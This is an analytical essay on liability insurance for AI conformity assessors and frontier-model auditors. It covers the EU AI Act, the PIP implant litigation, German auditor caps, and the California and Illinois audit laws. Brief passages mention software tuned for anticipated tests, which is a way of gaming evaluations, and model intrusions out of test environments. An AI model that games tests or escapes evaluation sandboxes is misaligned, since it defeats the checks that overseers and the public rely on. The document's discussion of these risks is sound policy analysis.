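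Suppose a notified body that has certified medical devices for years applies for designation. Its €10 million professional liability policy covers that work but contains a broad AI exclusion like Berkley's.

The body could argue that it has complied because it has liability insurance with a substantial limit, and the policy covers conformity assessment in general. The Act does not prohibit any particular exclusion, and all liability policies have some. The body might add that if insurers won't sell broader cover, an authority that required it would have no one to designate.

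It is hard to see how an authority could call a policy appropriate if it excludes everything connected with AI. Article 31(9) requires insurance for "conformity assessment activities", and the Act defines conformity assessment as a process that concerns high-risk AI systems, so a notified body's work on ordinary medical devices doesn't count. The exclusion would therefore remove nearly all the required cover, leaving perhaps a few claims over matters such as a misdirected email. The shortage of insurance is a reason for the state to assume the liability, as Article 31(9) allows, rather than for the authority to accept a policy that doesn't cover the work.

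Narrower exclusions are harder to judge. If a policy excludes only generative AI, a body designated for generative systems would not have appropriate cover, but a body designated for face-matching systems might, provided the insurer confirms that the exclusion doesn't apply to them. The authority could use the codes in the Omnibus to limit a body's designation to the types of AI that its policy covers.

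An exclusion could also be limited to the notified body's own use of AI, for example to draft its reports. The policy would still cover most mistakes in assessing other companies' systems, but not mistakes caused by the body's own AI tools. Whether such a policy is appropriate might depend on how much the body relies on these tools. The exclusion hardly matters if staff use a language model only to correct spelling, but it could apply to an error central to the assessment if they use one to review thousands of pages of a provider's technical documents.

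The simplest solution is for the insurer to add a clause stating that no AI exclusion applies to conformity assessments under the AI Act. An authority could require this clause for designation and check it again at each renewal. The notified body would also have to report any AI exclusion that its insurer added later, even if the policy's limit stayed the same, because the exclusion would be a relevant change to the documents the authority relied on.

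## The breast implant case and what a notified body's insurance is for

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system. PIP went bankrupt after French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and thousands of women have since sued TÜV Rheinland. German courts rejected their claims, but French courts have ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay millions of euros. The case is the closest precedent for the claims that notified bodies under the AI Act might need insurance to cover.

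### What TÜV Rheinland checked

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in October 1997 to carry out conformity assessments under Directive 93/42, the EU's medical device law at the time. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, which included inspecting the factory, and examine the documents describing how PIP designed and made its implants. It then had to return periodically to make sure PIP was following the approved system. The directive also allowed it to arrive unannounced and carry out tests.

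According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. During that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland confirms that it never tested the implants and argues that the law required it only to certify the quality management system.

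PIP's documents named an approved medical silicone, but for at least some of its implants PIP used an industrial gel that cost about a seventh as much, according to The Sun's *Court orders safety certifier to pay €60m for defective breast implants*. Before each announced visit, it switched production to the approved silicone and hid all traces of the industrial gel. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

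PIP sold about half a million implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84% of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). The reinsurer Gen Re estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants, and Courthouse News reported about 300,000 operations in 65 countries.

### The Court of Justice's ruling in Schmitt

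Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland for non-material damage, which includes pain and distress. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's federal court then asked the Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body, and whether a body that culpably failed in its duties was liable to patients.

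The Court of Justice held that a notified body had a duty to be alert. If evidence indicated that a device might not comply with the directive, the body had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through business records. The judges accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but a body that could ignore warning signs would not be doing its job.

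On liability, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Schmitt that notified bodies assess devices to protect the people who use them. But it held that a law can impose supervisory duties for people's benefit without giving them a right to compensation when the supervisor fails, particularly if the law contains no express rule granting one. The directive had no such rule, so national law determined the conditions for liability. National courts may not, however, treat these claims less favourably than similar domestic claims or make them practically impossible to bring.

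The directive also required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, in wording very close to that of Article 31(9) of the AI Act. The Court of Justice declined to infer from this requirement that patients had a right to sue, because the directive gave no further detail, although a patient could argue that the insurance would be pointless without such a right. Article 31(9) adds the word "appropriate" but doesn't specify who can claim or on what grounds, so the same reasoning probably applies to it. If it does, a notified body's insurer will owe victims nothing unless national law makes the body liable to them.

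### Hundreds of dismissals in Germany

In June 2017, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's federal court of justice, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). In a second case that reached the court, a public health insurer wanted TÜV Rheinland to repay the €50,287.15 it had spent on further operations for 26 women. The lower courts had decided that TÜV Rheinland owed patients no duty, so they saw no need to examine whether it had been careless.

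The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) rejected a contract claim against TÜV Rheinland but allowed a tort claim to go forward. German law sometimes lets an outsider claim under a contract between two other parties. The judges refused to extend TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP to outsiders because PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to gain access to the market, and the contract was not meant to protect patients. A person can also claim in tort, which does not require a contract, if the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like them. The judges held that the German rules on notified bodies for the riskiest medical devices were such a law, and sent the case back to the appeal court.

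This ruling could matter for AI because a patient harmed by badly assessed diagnostic software could argue that the AI Act's rules on notified bodies also exist to protect patients. The patient would still have to prove that the notified body breached those rules and that the breach caused the injury.

The women who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany did not succeed. In November 2023 the company announced that a court had dismissed the last German claim. It counted more than 240 decisions in its favour by 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and said that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. It called the German courts unanimous "across all instances". That may be true of the final results, but in 2020 the federal court had overturned a dismissal.

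### French courts find TÜV Rheinland liable

The first large French case began in the commercial court in Toulon, near PIP's factory. Six distributors claimed €28 million, and more than 1,600 women claimed €16,000 each, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. In November 2013 the court found TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary liable. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence refused to suspend provisional payments of €3,000 each to nearly 1,700 women while TÜV Rheinland appealed, the newspaper reported. The payments came to about €5.1 million. In July 2015 the same appeal court reversed the judgment and found that TÜV Rheinland had not been at fault. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, later quashed that decision and sent the case to the Paris appeal court.

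In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled for a second, much larger group and ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. The payments were advances on compensation for anxiety, and medical experts would assess each woman's full loss later. Most of the women lived outside France, and many were Latin American, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld the award for 13,456 women. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the implant model TÜV Rheinland certified. This reduced the provisional payments to about €40 million.

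PIP had only one authorised gel supplier, and the appeal court reasoned that the amount of gel PIP bought from it over several years clearly did not match the number of implants PIP made. TÜV Rheinland could have discovered this by checking PIP's stock records. The court held that the mismatch would have called for unannounced inspections, which would necessarily have exposed the fraud.

This is hard to reconcile with the ruling in Schmitt that a notified body has no general duty to examine business records. The French judges thought a notified body must be especially vigilant with products suspected of endangering patients, and counted breast implants among them. The German appeal court in Schmitt's case had found announced visits sufficient because TÜV Rheinland had no reason to suspect PIP. The two courts disagreed about how much suspicion a notified body needs before it must look further.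 TÜV Rheinland fairly points out that its job was not to track down fraud, and the mismatch looks more obvious now than it would have in 2005. But comparing purchases with output is a routine check, and one might expect a body that certifies a production system to make it.

Not all French appeal courts agreed with the one in Aix-en-Provence. TÜV Rheinland cites a January 2021 decision in its favour by the Versailles court. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the Paris court rejected many claims in May 2021 but held that some evidence could have led the company to take further measures from September 2006. On that view, a woman who received her implants in 2005 would have a much weaker claim than one who received them in 2007.

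The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability in May 2023, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. In February 2023 the Aix-en-Provence court had already awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

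The latest known decision came on 29 January 2026, when the Toulon court awarded final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women, 341 of them British. Their lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years. If all 13,456 women from the 2021 judgment eventually received the 2023 average, TÜV Rheinland would owe them about €223 million. This is a rough estimate, because the 2023 average is based on only 13 women, who may not be representative.

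### The manufacturer's insurance and why it stopped at the border

PIP had its own liability insurance, as French law requires of medical device manufacturers. Several insurers had refused to cover it, so in 2005 the Bureau central de tarification, a French authority that can compel an insurer to accept a customer, ordered a company that later became part of Allianz to issue a policy. The authority based the premium on PIP's sales in France, and the policy covered only harm that occurred there.

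The limits were €3 million per case of serial damage (many losses from the same defect) and €10 million per insurance year, according to Advocate General Bobek's advice to the Court of Justice (*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 6 February 2020*). If all the claims counted as one case, €3 million would have covered the average 2023 award for only 181 women.

A German patient, called RB in the court papers, received PIP implants in Germany in 2006. She sued her doctor, TÜV Rheinland, and the manufacturer's insurer, Allianz. French law allowed victims to claim directly from the insurer, but Allianz replied that its policy did not cover harm in Germany. RB argued that this territorial limit broke the EU treaty's ban on discrimination by nationality, since most of the patients it left without cover were foreign.

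In *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (C-581/18, 2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ban applies only to situations within the scope of EU law, and that this one fell outside it. No EU legislation required device manufacturers to buy liability insurance or regulated the policies they bought. EU law did regulate car insurance, and required it to cover accidents in other member states.

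The Court also looked for a connection with the freedoms to move, trade and provide services across borders, and found none. RB had received her treatment in the country where she lived. The manufacturer and its insurer were both French, so neither had bought or sold insurance across a border. The clause did not stop anyone from selling the implants in Germany. EU law therefore gave RB no way to challenge the clause.

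Allianz tried to cancel PIP's policy, arguing that the contract was void because PIP had deliberately lied about its gel. A French appeal court accepted in principle that Allianz had to compensate women who had received their implants in mainland France or Monaco, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. It rejected the claims of two claimants whose operations took place in Italy and Canada.

The Allianz policy in dispute in case C-581/18 belonged to PIP, although the case's name can suggest that Allianz insured TÜV Rheinland. The directive required TÜV Rheinland to hold its own liability insurance. Neither of the Court of Justice's judgments identifies TÜV Rheinland's insurer or gives a policy limit, and no figure for its cover appears to be public. It is therefore unclear how much of the compensation an insurer has paid and how much TÜV Rheinland has paid itself.

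### Choosing appropriate cover under Article 31(9)

Gen Re suggests that PIP's inadequate insurance was probably part of the reason so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. A small company selling diagnostic software could also go bankrupt after a serious failure, and the AI Act does not require providers to carry insurance. The notified body may then be the only defendant with money. French and German courts can generally make one of several liable defendants pay the whole loss. That defendant must then recover the others' shares itself, and it will recover nothing from a bankrupt provider. An authority deciding whether a body's insurance limit is appropriate should therefore consider what the body would owe if the provider could pay nothing.

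A notified body may also need its insurance long after it has finished the work. TÜV Rheinland started assessing PIP in 1997, the fraud emerged in 2010, and courts are still setting individual awards in 2026. If an insurer had grouped all the PIP claims into the policy year of the first one, the first provisional payments in France would have used up a €5 million limit, however much insurance the body bought later.

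Those payments came before any final judgment, and TÜV Rheinland then won its appeal in 2015. A notified body needs to know whether its insurer will fund a provisional award or wait for the appeals to end. If the insurer waits, the body must pay the award itself, perhaps while it is losing customers.

Successful defences can also be expensive. If each of the 240 German decisions had cost a hypothetical €20,000 to defend, the total would be €4.8 million. German courts usually order the losing side to pay much of the winner's legal costs, so TÜV Rheinland may have recovered a good part of what it spent. But an insurer has to pay its lawyers before it can recover those costs, and where defence costs count against the policy limit, winning many cases in one country could leave little to compensate victims in another.

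The policy's territorial limits need particular care because victims may not sue in their home country. British women won compensation in Toulon, while German women who sued in Germany received nothing. PIP's certificate also helped it sell implants in Latin America. A policy that covered only injuries in the EU would have excluded many of the claimants, even though they sued in a French court. Allianz's policy for PIP shows that a national authority can approve a territorial limit without considering patients abroad. The authority that checks a notified body's insurance under Article 31(9) could make the same mistake.

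The hardest problem for an insurer is that one mistake can lead to thousands of claims. A surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient. The Aix-en-Provence court found that TÜV Rheinland had failed to compare two sets of figures, and this single failure made it liable to 13,456 women. Checking that a notified body has made few mistakes in the past doesn't reduce this risk much.

### Where certifying software differs

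A software error could spread further and faster than PIP's gel. PIP had to manufacture and ship every implant, whereas a provider can install the same faulty model in hundreds of hospitals within days. The provider can also correct the model remotely, while many women needed surgery to remove their implants. A quick correction would limit new victims but would not help patients whose tumours the software had already missed.

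Proving a claim over diagnostic software would be different too. The 6,205 women whose claims failed in 2021 could not establish which implants they had. A hospital's computer records may show which version of a program analysed a scan, but a patient might never learn that software was involved. Even with the records, the patient may struggle to prove that the software caused the harm. An implant acts directly on the body, while diagnostic software often advises a doctor, who might have noticed a tumour that the software missed. The notified body's insurer would therefore have a stronger argument that somebody else was responsible.

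A dishonest provider could deceive a notified body much as PIP did, by submitting one version of its software for assessment and selling another. The body could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the version it assessed and comparing it with the fingerprint of the version on sale. That check would be cheaper than auditing a factory's purchases, so a court might be less forgiving of a body that omitted it. The check would not reveal that the provider had tuned its software for tests it knew were coming, which is closer to PIP's practice of preparing for announced visits.

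Many claims over AI may involve no deception. In the chest scan example, the notified body overlooked a gap in the provider's testing. TÜV Rheinland's main defence was that PIP had hidden the truth. A body that misread the documents could not use that defence, so its insurer should expect to lose such cases more often.

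## How much insurance the law requires of certifiers and AI auditors

TÜV Rheinland has fought implant claims for more than a decade and is large enough to still pay damages. A small certifier that made the same mistake might go bankrupt after the first judgment. In other professions, legislators have addressed this risk by requiring certifiers to buy insurance, capping their liability, or both. The new rules on frontier AI audits neither require insurance nor cap liability.

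### Why a legislator would make insurance compulsory

A judgment-proof certifier, one that cannot pay for the harm it causes, leaves its victims uncompensated. It also has too little reason to be careful, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 for any such business.

Suppose an uninsured evaluator with $2 million in assets could cut its chance of a negligent false clearance from 1% to 0.5% by spending another $100,000 on testing. If a false clearance would cause $40 million of harm, the extra testing would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm, twice its cost. But the evaluator can lose no more than its $2 million, so the testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $10,000. If it considered only money, it would skip the tests.

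Insurance encourages care only if taking more care lowers the premium. With a $5 million policy priced exactly to the risk, the extra testing would save the evaluator $35,000, including $25,000 in premiums, but it would cost more than that. The policy limit would have to reach $18 million for the testing to pay for itself. A modest compulsory minimum can therefore compensate some victims without doing much to make evaluators careful.

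These figures leave out reputation and conscience. A nonprofit such as METR presumably doesn't decide how much to test by calculating its expected damages. The problem is more serious for a firm that competes on price for audits the law requires, because the developer chooses its auditor and an auditor without insurance can charge less.

The opposite danger is that a legislator requires insurance nobody will sell. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. If a law required cover without such an exclusion, insurers would in effect decide who could work as an auditor. A large accounting firm could probably get a policy, but a specialist evaluator might not, even if it was much better at finding dangerous abilities. A government can order an insurer to accept a customer,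 as France did for PIP, but PIP's policy was small and applied only in France.

### German auditors: compulsory cover and a cap on liability

Germany requires the auditors who check companies' annual accounts to carry professional liability insurance. Section 54 of the Wirtschaftsprüferordnung, the law that governs the profession, sets a minimum of €1 million per claim. An auditor who stops carrying the insurance can lose the right to practise.

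Section 323 of the Commercial Code caps what the auditor can owe for each audit:

| Audited company | Cap for ordinary negligence | Cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Company whose securities trade on a regulated market | €16 million | None |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million |
| Any other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

The liability caps apply per audit, however many mistakes the auditor made, and the auditor cannot negotiate a lower one. They do not cover intentional wrongdoing, for which liability is unlimited. Parliament raised the caps in 2021 after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose auditor had approved its accounts for years. Until then, a negligent auditor owed at most €4 million to a listed company and €1 million to most others.

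A statutory cap on liability is useful mainly because it lets the auditor buy enough insurance, since the policy limit already restricts the insurer's exposure. If liability were unlimited, no affordable policy would cover the worst case. With the cap, an auditor of ordinary companies can buy a €1.5 million policy that fully covers damages for ordinary negligence in any one audit. The cap also makes claims easier to price. A company that has lost €50 million can recover no more than one that has lost €2 million, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate how large the biggest losses might be.

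The rest of the loss stays with the audited company. Suppose a careless audit lets a fraud continue at a listed company, which loses €100 million. The auditor owes €16 million. If it bought only the compulsory minimum, its insurer pays €1 million and the auditor must pay the other €15 million itself. The company bears the remaining €84 million, which also hurts its shareholders and perhaps its creditors. Even the lowest cap is €500,000 above the compulsory minimum, so the German system does not guarantee that an insurer will pay everything an auditor owes.

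German auditors' insurance covers errors made during the policy term, however late the claim arrives, so an auditor who retires doesn't need to keep renewing a policy to insure old work. If legislators applied the same rule to AI evaluators, they would avoid the gap in coverage that claims-made policies leave when an evaluator closes or changes its legal form.

The caps would be harder to copy for AI auditors. They limit claims by the audited company and its affiliates, and the compulsory insurance covers financial losses, not injuries. Investors and other outsiders can sue a German auditor only on narrow grounds. A false clearance of a frontier model mostly harms outsiders, some of whom may be injured or killed. Shareholders who bear the loss above a cap at least chose to invest and can spread their money over many companies, unlike patients in a hospital that a criminal attacks with an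 AI model.

### Classification societies: minimum amounts for a state's claim

Classification societies inspect ships, and many governments authorise them to issue safety certificates on the state's behalf. EU states that do this must follow Directive 2009/15/EC, which requires a formal agreement with each society. If a court orders the state to compensate the victims of an accident, the agreement must let the state recover the money from the society to the extent that the society caused the harm.

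If the society acted wilfully or with gross negligence, the state can recover the society's whole share. For ordinary negligence, the state may agree to a cap of at least €4 million for death and injury and at least €2 million for property damage. The directive does not require the society to insure against this liability, although a state could add that condition to its agreement.

Suppose a ferry sinks because a society carelessly passed a corroded hull, and a court orders the state to pay €60 million to the injured passengers and the families of the dead. If the agreement contains the lowest permitted cap, the society reimburses the state €4 million and taxpayers bear the other €56 million. Like a German auditor's cap, this one gives the society a known amount to insure, but here the state covers the excess, so the victims receive the same amount with or without the cap.

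That arrangement works for victims because the state is answerable for inspections it has delegated. The directive governs only the state's claim against the society, so passengers who sue the society directly must rely on national law. The arrangement would be a poor model for AI auditors unless a government was prepared to answer for their work, which California has taken care to avoid.

### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

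California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a public registry. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would count only if it were part of such an audit.

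To register, an auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services, in 500 words or fewer
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about accuracy

The agency may adopt regulations and further standards "governing independence, objectivity, integrity, competence, or professional conduct", a list that does not mention insurance. The agency could argue that professional conduct includes carrying insurance, but an auditor that could not find a policy would reply that the legislature chose the list and left insurance out.

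AB 1405 could still affect claims against auditors. It requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, describe the limits of each audit, and keep their supporting documents for at least 10 years. They would have to keep these documents even if their insurance had lapsed. A claimant who alleges negligence could compare the audit with those standards and request the documents.

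SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the designation criteria. The agency must consider how an applicant assesses risk and manages conflicts of interest, and whether the applicant is independent and its staff are expert enough. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a designation. The grounds it has to consider include a lapse in cybersecurity but not a lapse in insurance.

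Because the four criteria are only a minimum, the agency has more room to add an insurance requirement here than under AB 1405. It must also align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable. The groups it should consult include auditors, developers and universities. Insurers are not listed, but the agency may consult anyone else it thinks relevant. Asking insurers before January 2028 would at least show whether they would sell such a policy.

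Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but they may want to, because SB 813 makes an audit that meets the agency's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit alleging that their AI caused harm. A good audit could help a developer persuade a court that it was careful. If the audit was careless, the victim may lose against the developer partly because of it and have only the auditor left to sue. SB 813 has no provision to ensure that the auditor could pay. The victim also could not easily blame the state, because AB 1405 disclaims any state endorsement of the auditors it registers, and SB 813 disclaims any state endorsement of the AI systems assessed under it.

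### Illinois requires audits without regulating auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

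The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework, but does not have to test the model. If the framework promises a careful assessment of dangerous capabilities and the developer's assessment was poor, an auditor that reports substantial compliance has made a mistake very close to a false clearance.

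The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require auditors to be insured. It sets few conditions for an auditor, who must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and have experience working with people who know frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A lead auditor must sign the report.

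Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They run an AI assurance company and so would benefit from a new profession, but the gap is real. The law prohibits a financial interest, and a joint research project need not create one, so they go too far in claiming that it forbids auditors with research relationships to developers.

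The penalties in SB 315 apply to the developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. An auditor that signs a careless report faces no penalty under the law. The law creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue anyone for violating it, but they keep their existing legal rights. Someone harmed by a negligent audit could still sue for negligence if a court accepted that the auditor owed them a duty of care. SB 315 has no equivalent of California's rule on how much weight an audit carries in court.

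### The EU's code of practice and the White House accord

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent external evaluators in most cases. The qualifications cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but the code does not mention liability insurance. Following the code can help a developer show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not prove it.

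The code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. If the Commission ever added insurance to the qualifications and few evaluators could buy a policy, developers could truthfully report that they had found nobody suitable and rely on their own tests. The insurance requirement would then reduce the amount of outside evaluation, though it was meant to make such evaluation more dependable.

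The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is less detailed, and none of its four commitments concerns insurance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agree to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). The accord does not appoint an auditor or specify a testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard).

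The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law, and they plan to meet to set standards. They could agree to hire only insured auditors without waiting for a law.

| Rule | Main dates | Legal weight of the assessment | Must the assessor be insured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31(9) | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Certificate needed before certain high-risk systems go on sale | Yes, unless the state takes on the liability |
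| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Following the code helps show compliance but is not conclusive | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, audits from 1 January 2028 | Not specified | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Relevant to a lawsuit over AI harm but not conclusive | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026, registration required from 1 January 2029 | Not specified | No |
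| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | No |

A notified body that checks a face-matching system must therefore carry insurance, but a firm that audits the developer of the world's most capable model doesn't have to. The difference doesn't seem to reflect a judgment about risk, since Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The EU's insurance requirement comes from decades of product law, whereas the American laws are new and their drafters had no established auditing profession to regulate.

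### Should frontier auditors have to carry insurance?

The case for requiring auditors to carry insurance is strongest in Illinois. The state makes developers buy audits and publish the results, so people who never dealt with the auditor may rely on its report. Illinois does not license auditors, and an insurer would be another outsider with a reason to check whether a new firm was competent. Mandatory minimum coverage would also stop auditors from winning work by going uninsured.

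Cost is a weak objection there. Assuming a 1% chance of a claim that uses up a $5 million limit, the earlier price formula gives a premium of $83,000 per engagement. Even if the auditor passed the whole premium on to the smallest developer the law covers, it would be less than 0.02% of that developer's annual revenue.

A much stronger objection to requiring insurance is that auditors may be unable to buy it. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance broker Marsh Risk, told Hindustan Times that there is "too little capacity" for every part of the risk created by the AI boom, though he added that this was changing. If no suitable auditor could buy a policy, an Illinois developer would have to break the law through no fault of its own. It might pay the $1 million penalty, leaving the public without an audit.

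Insurance can also attract lawsuits, because a claimant's lawyer has much more reason to sue a small evaluator with a $5 million policy than one with no money. Some of those claims would compensate people who deserve it, but others would take up the time of the few specialists able to do this work. No claim against a frontier evaluator is publicly known, so legislators cannot yet point to a victim whom compulsory insurance would have helped.

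A legislator could reduce these problems by setting different minimums for different auditors. The developer's revenue is a better basis for the minimum than the auditor's, because a developer with more customers can usually spread a faulty model further and can afford a higher fee. Illinois already uses developer revenue to decide who needs an audit. Basing the minimum on the auditor's revenue would make it easier for small firms to enter the market, but a five-person firm can miss the same dangerous ability as a global one and has fewer assets with which to pay. The lowest minimums would therefore apply where victims most need insurance.

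The type of engagement may matter most in setting an insurance minimum. A compliance audit under SB 315 resembles work that insurers already cover, so a minimum of a few million dollars seems realistic. For cyberattack tests, the law should require a policy that expressly covers intrusions by the model. It could require only disclosure for voluntary research on dangerous capabilities, which is the hardest work to insure. An earlier version of SB 813 shows how a statute could draw such lines. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created minimum standards for legal compliance and separate advanced standards for safety. The enacted law contains neither set of standards, but a legislator could attach a different insurance minimum to each.

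Any requirement would need to specify what the policy covers as well as a dollar amount, because an auditor could satisfy a bare $5 million minimum with a policy that excluded everything connected with AI. The law would also have to require cover for claims made years after an audit, and AB 1405's 10-year record-keeping period suggests a reasonable length. To avoid shutting out auditors whom insurers refuse, the law could accept a bank guarantee or money held in trust instead. A nonprofit with donations in the bank might manage this, although it could not then spend that money on testing.

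California could start by asking auditors to state on its registration form their policy limit and whether the policy excludes AI. This would cost almost nothing. Developers could see which auditors were insured before hiring one, and legislators would learn how many auditors can buy cover. Disclosure would not compensate victims, however, and it might show claimants whom to sue.

There is still time to do this before the first compulsory audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". But if Illinois acts alone, developers may be able to avoid its rule. SB 315 lets them comply instead through a designated federal law or guidance document whose audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The Illinois agency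 would decide whether an audit by an uninsured firm is "substantially equivalent" to one by an insured firm.

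## How premiums and policy terms could change evaluation methods

An insurer that may have to pay for an evaluator's mistakes has a reason to care how the evaluator works. It can act on that interest before it sells a policy, while the policy runs, and after something goes wrong. There is no public example yet of an insurer changing how a frontier evaluator runs its tests, so most of what follows is inferred from how insurers treat other customers.

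### From the application form to the aftermath of a loss

An insurer's influence starts with the application form. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking companies that use AI agents how much the system can do without human approval, who manages its risks and what that person's track record is. An insurer could ask an evaluator whether its test machines can reach the internet, and who checked. Corvus can void a policy over a misstated material fact, so before signing the form, a careful manager would have an engineer try to open an outside connection from inside each test environment. That check takes little work, and it might have caught the kind of fault behind the 2026 intrusions.

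An evaluator's answer on an insurer's form proves little by itself, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. For example, an evaluator could report that all its test environments are isolated when it has isolated 19 and overlooked a twentieth.

The insurer can also refuse to cover an evaluator that doesn't follow a particular standard. For example, a standard that required at least 60 attempts at each dangerous task would prevent some false clearances. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, an evaluator that tries once will miss the ability 95% of the time, while one that makes 60 independent attempts will miss it only about 5% of the time. Capability testing has no accepted standard yet, so an insurer would have to write one or persuade someone else to.

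Other terms apply after the policy begins. If cover depends on keeping complete records of every test, an evaluator that deletes them could lose the whole $5 million, so it has a far stronger incentive to keep them than a discount would give. Trout and colleagues want companies to log what an AI agent received, what it produced and which tools it used, so that claims staff can work out what caused a loss. An evaluator under this kind of condition would keep its logs for years, including those of failed and abandoned runs. It would need the developer's agreement, because a confidentiality clause may require it to delete test data when the project ends. Strict conditions can also hurt victims. If the evaluator loses one unimportant file and the insurer refuses to pay, the hospital group in the earlier example loses its best source of compensation.

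Price differences leave the evaluator more choice. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. If an evaluator paid $100,000 a year and could save 25% by having an outside specialist review its most serious findings, it would gain from any review that cost less than $25,000. For that price, a specialist could probably reread the evidence behind a few reports but not repeat the tests.

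Policy exclusions can change what an evaluator tests and how. If the policy excludes attacks carried out over the live internet, the evaluator may build a simulated network instead. The simulation protects outsiders, but the model may behave differently there. If the policy excludes biological weapons, as Corvus's does, the evaluator might drop those tests and narrow its written conclusion from "We found no dangerous abilities" to "We tested only for cyber abilities and reached no conclusion about biology." The narrower conclusion is more accurate, but the developer still needs someone else to test for biological abilities.

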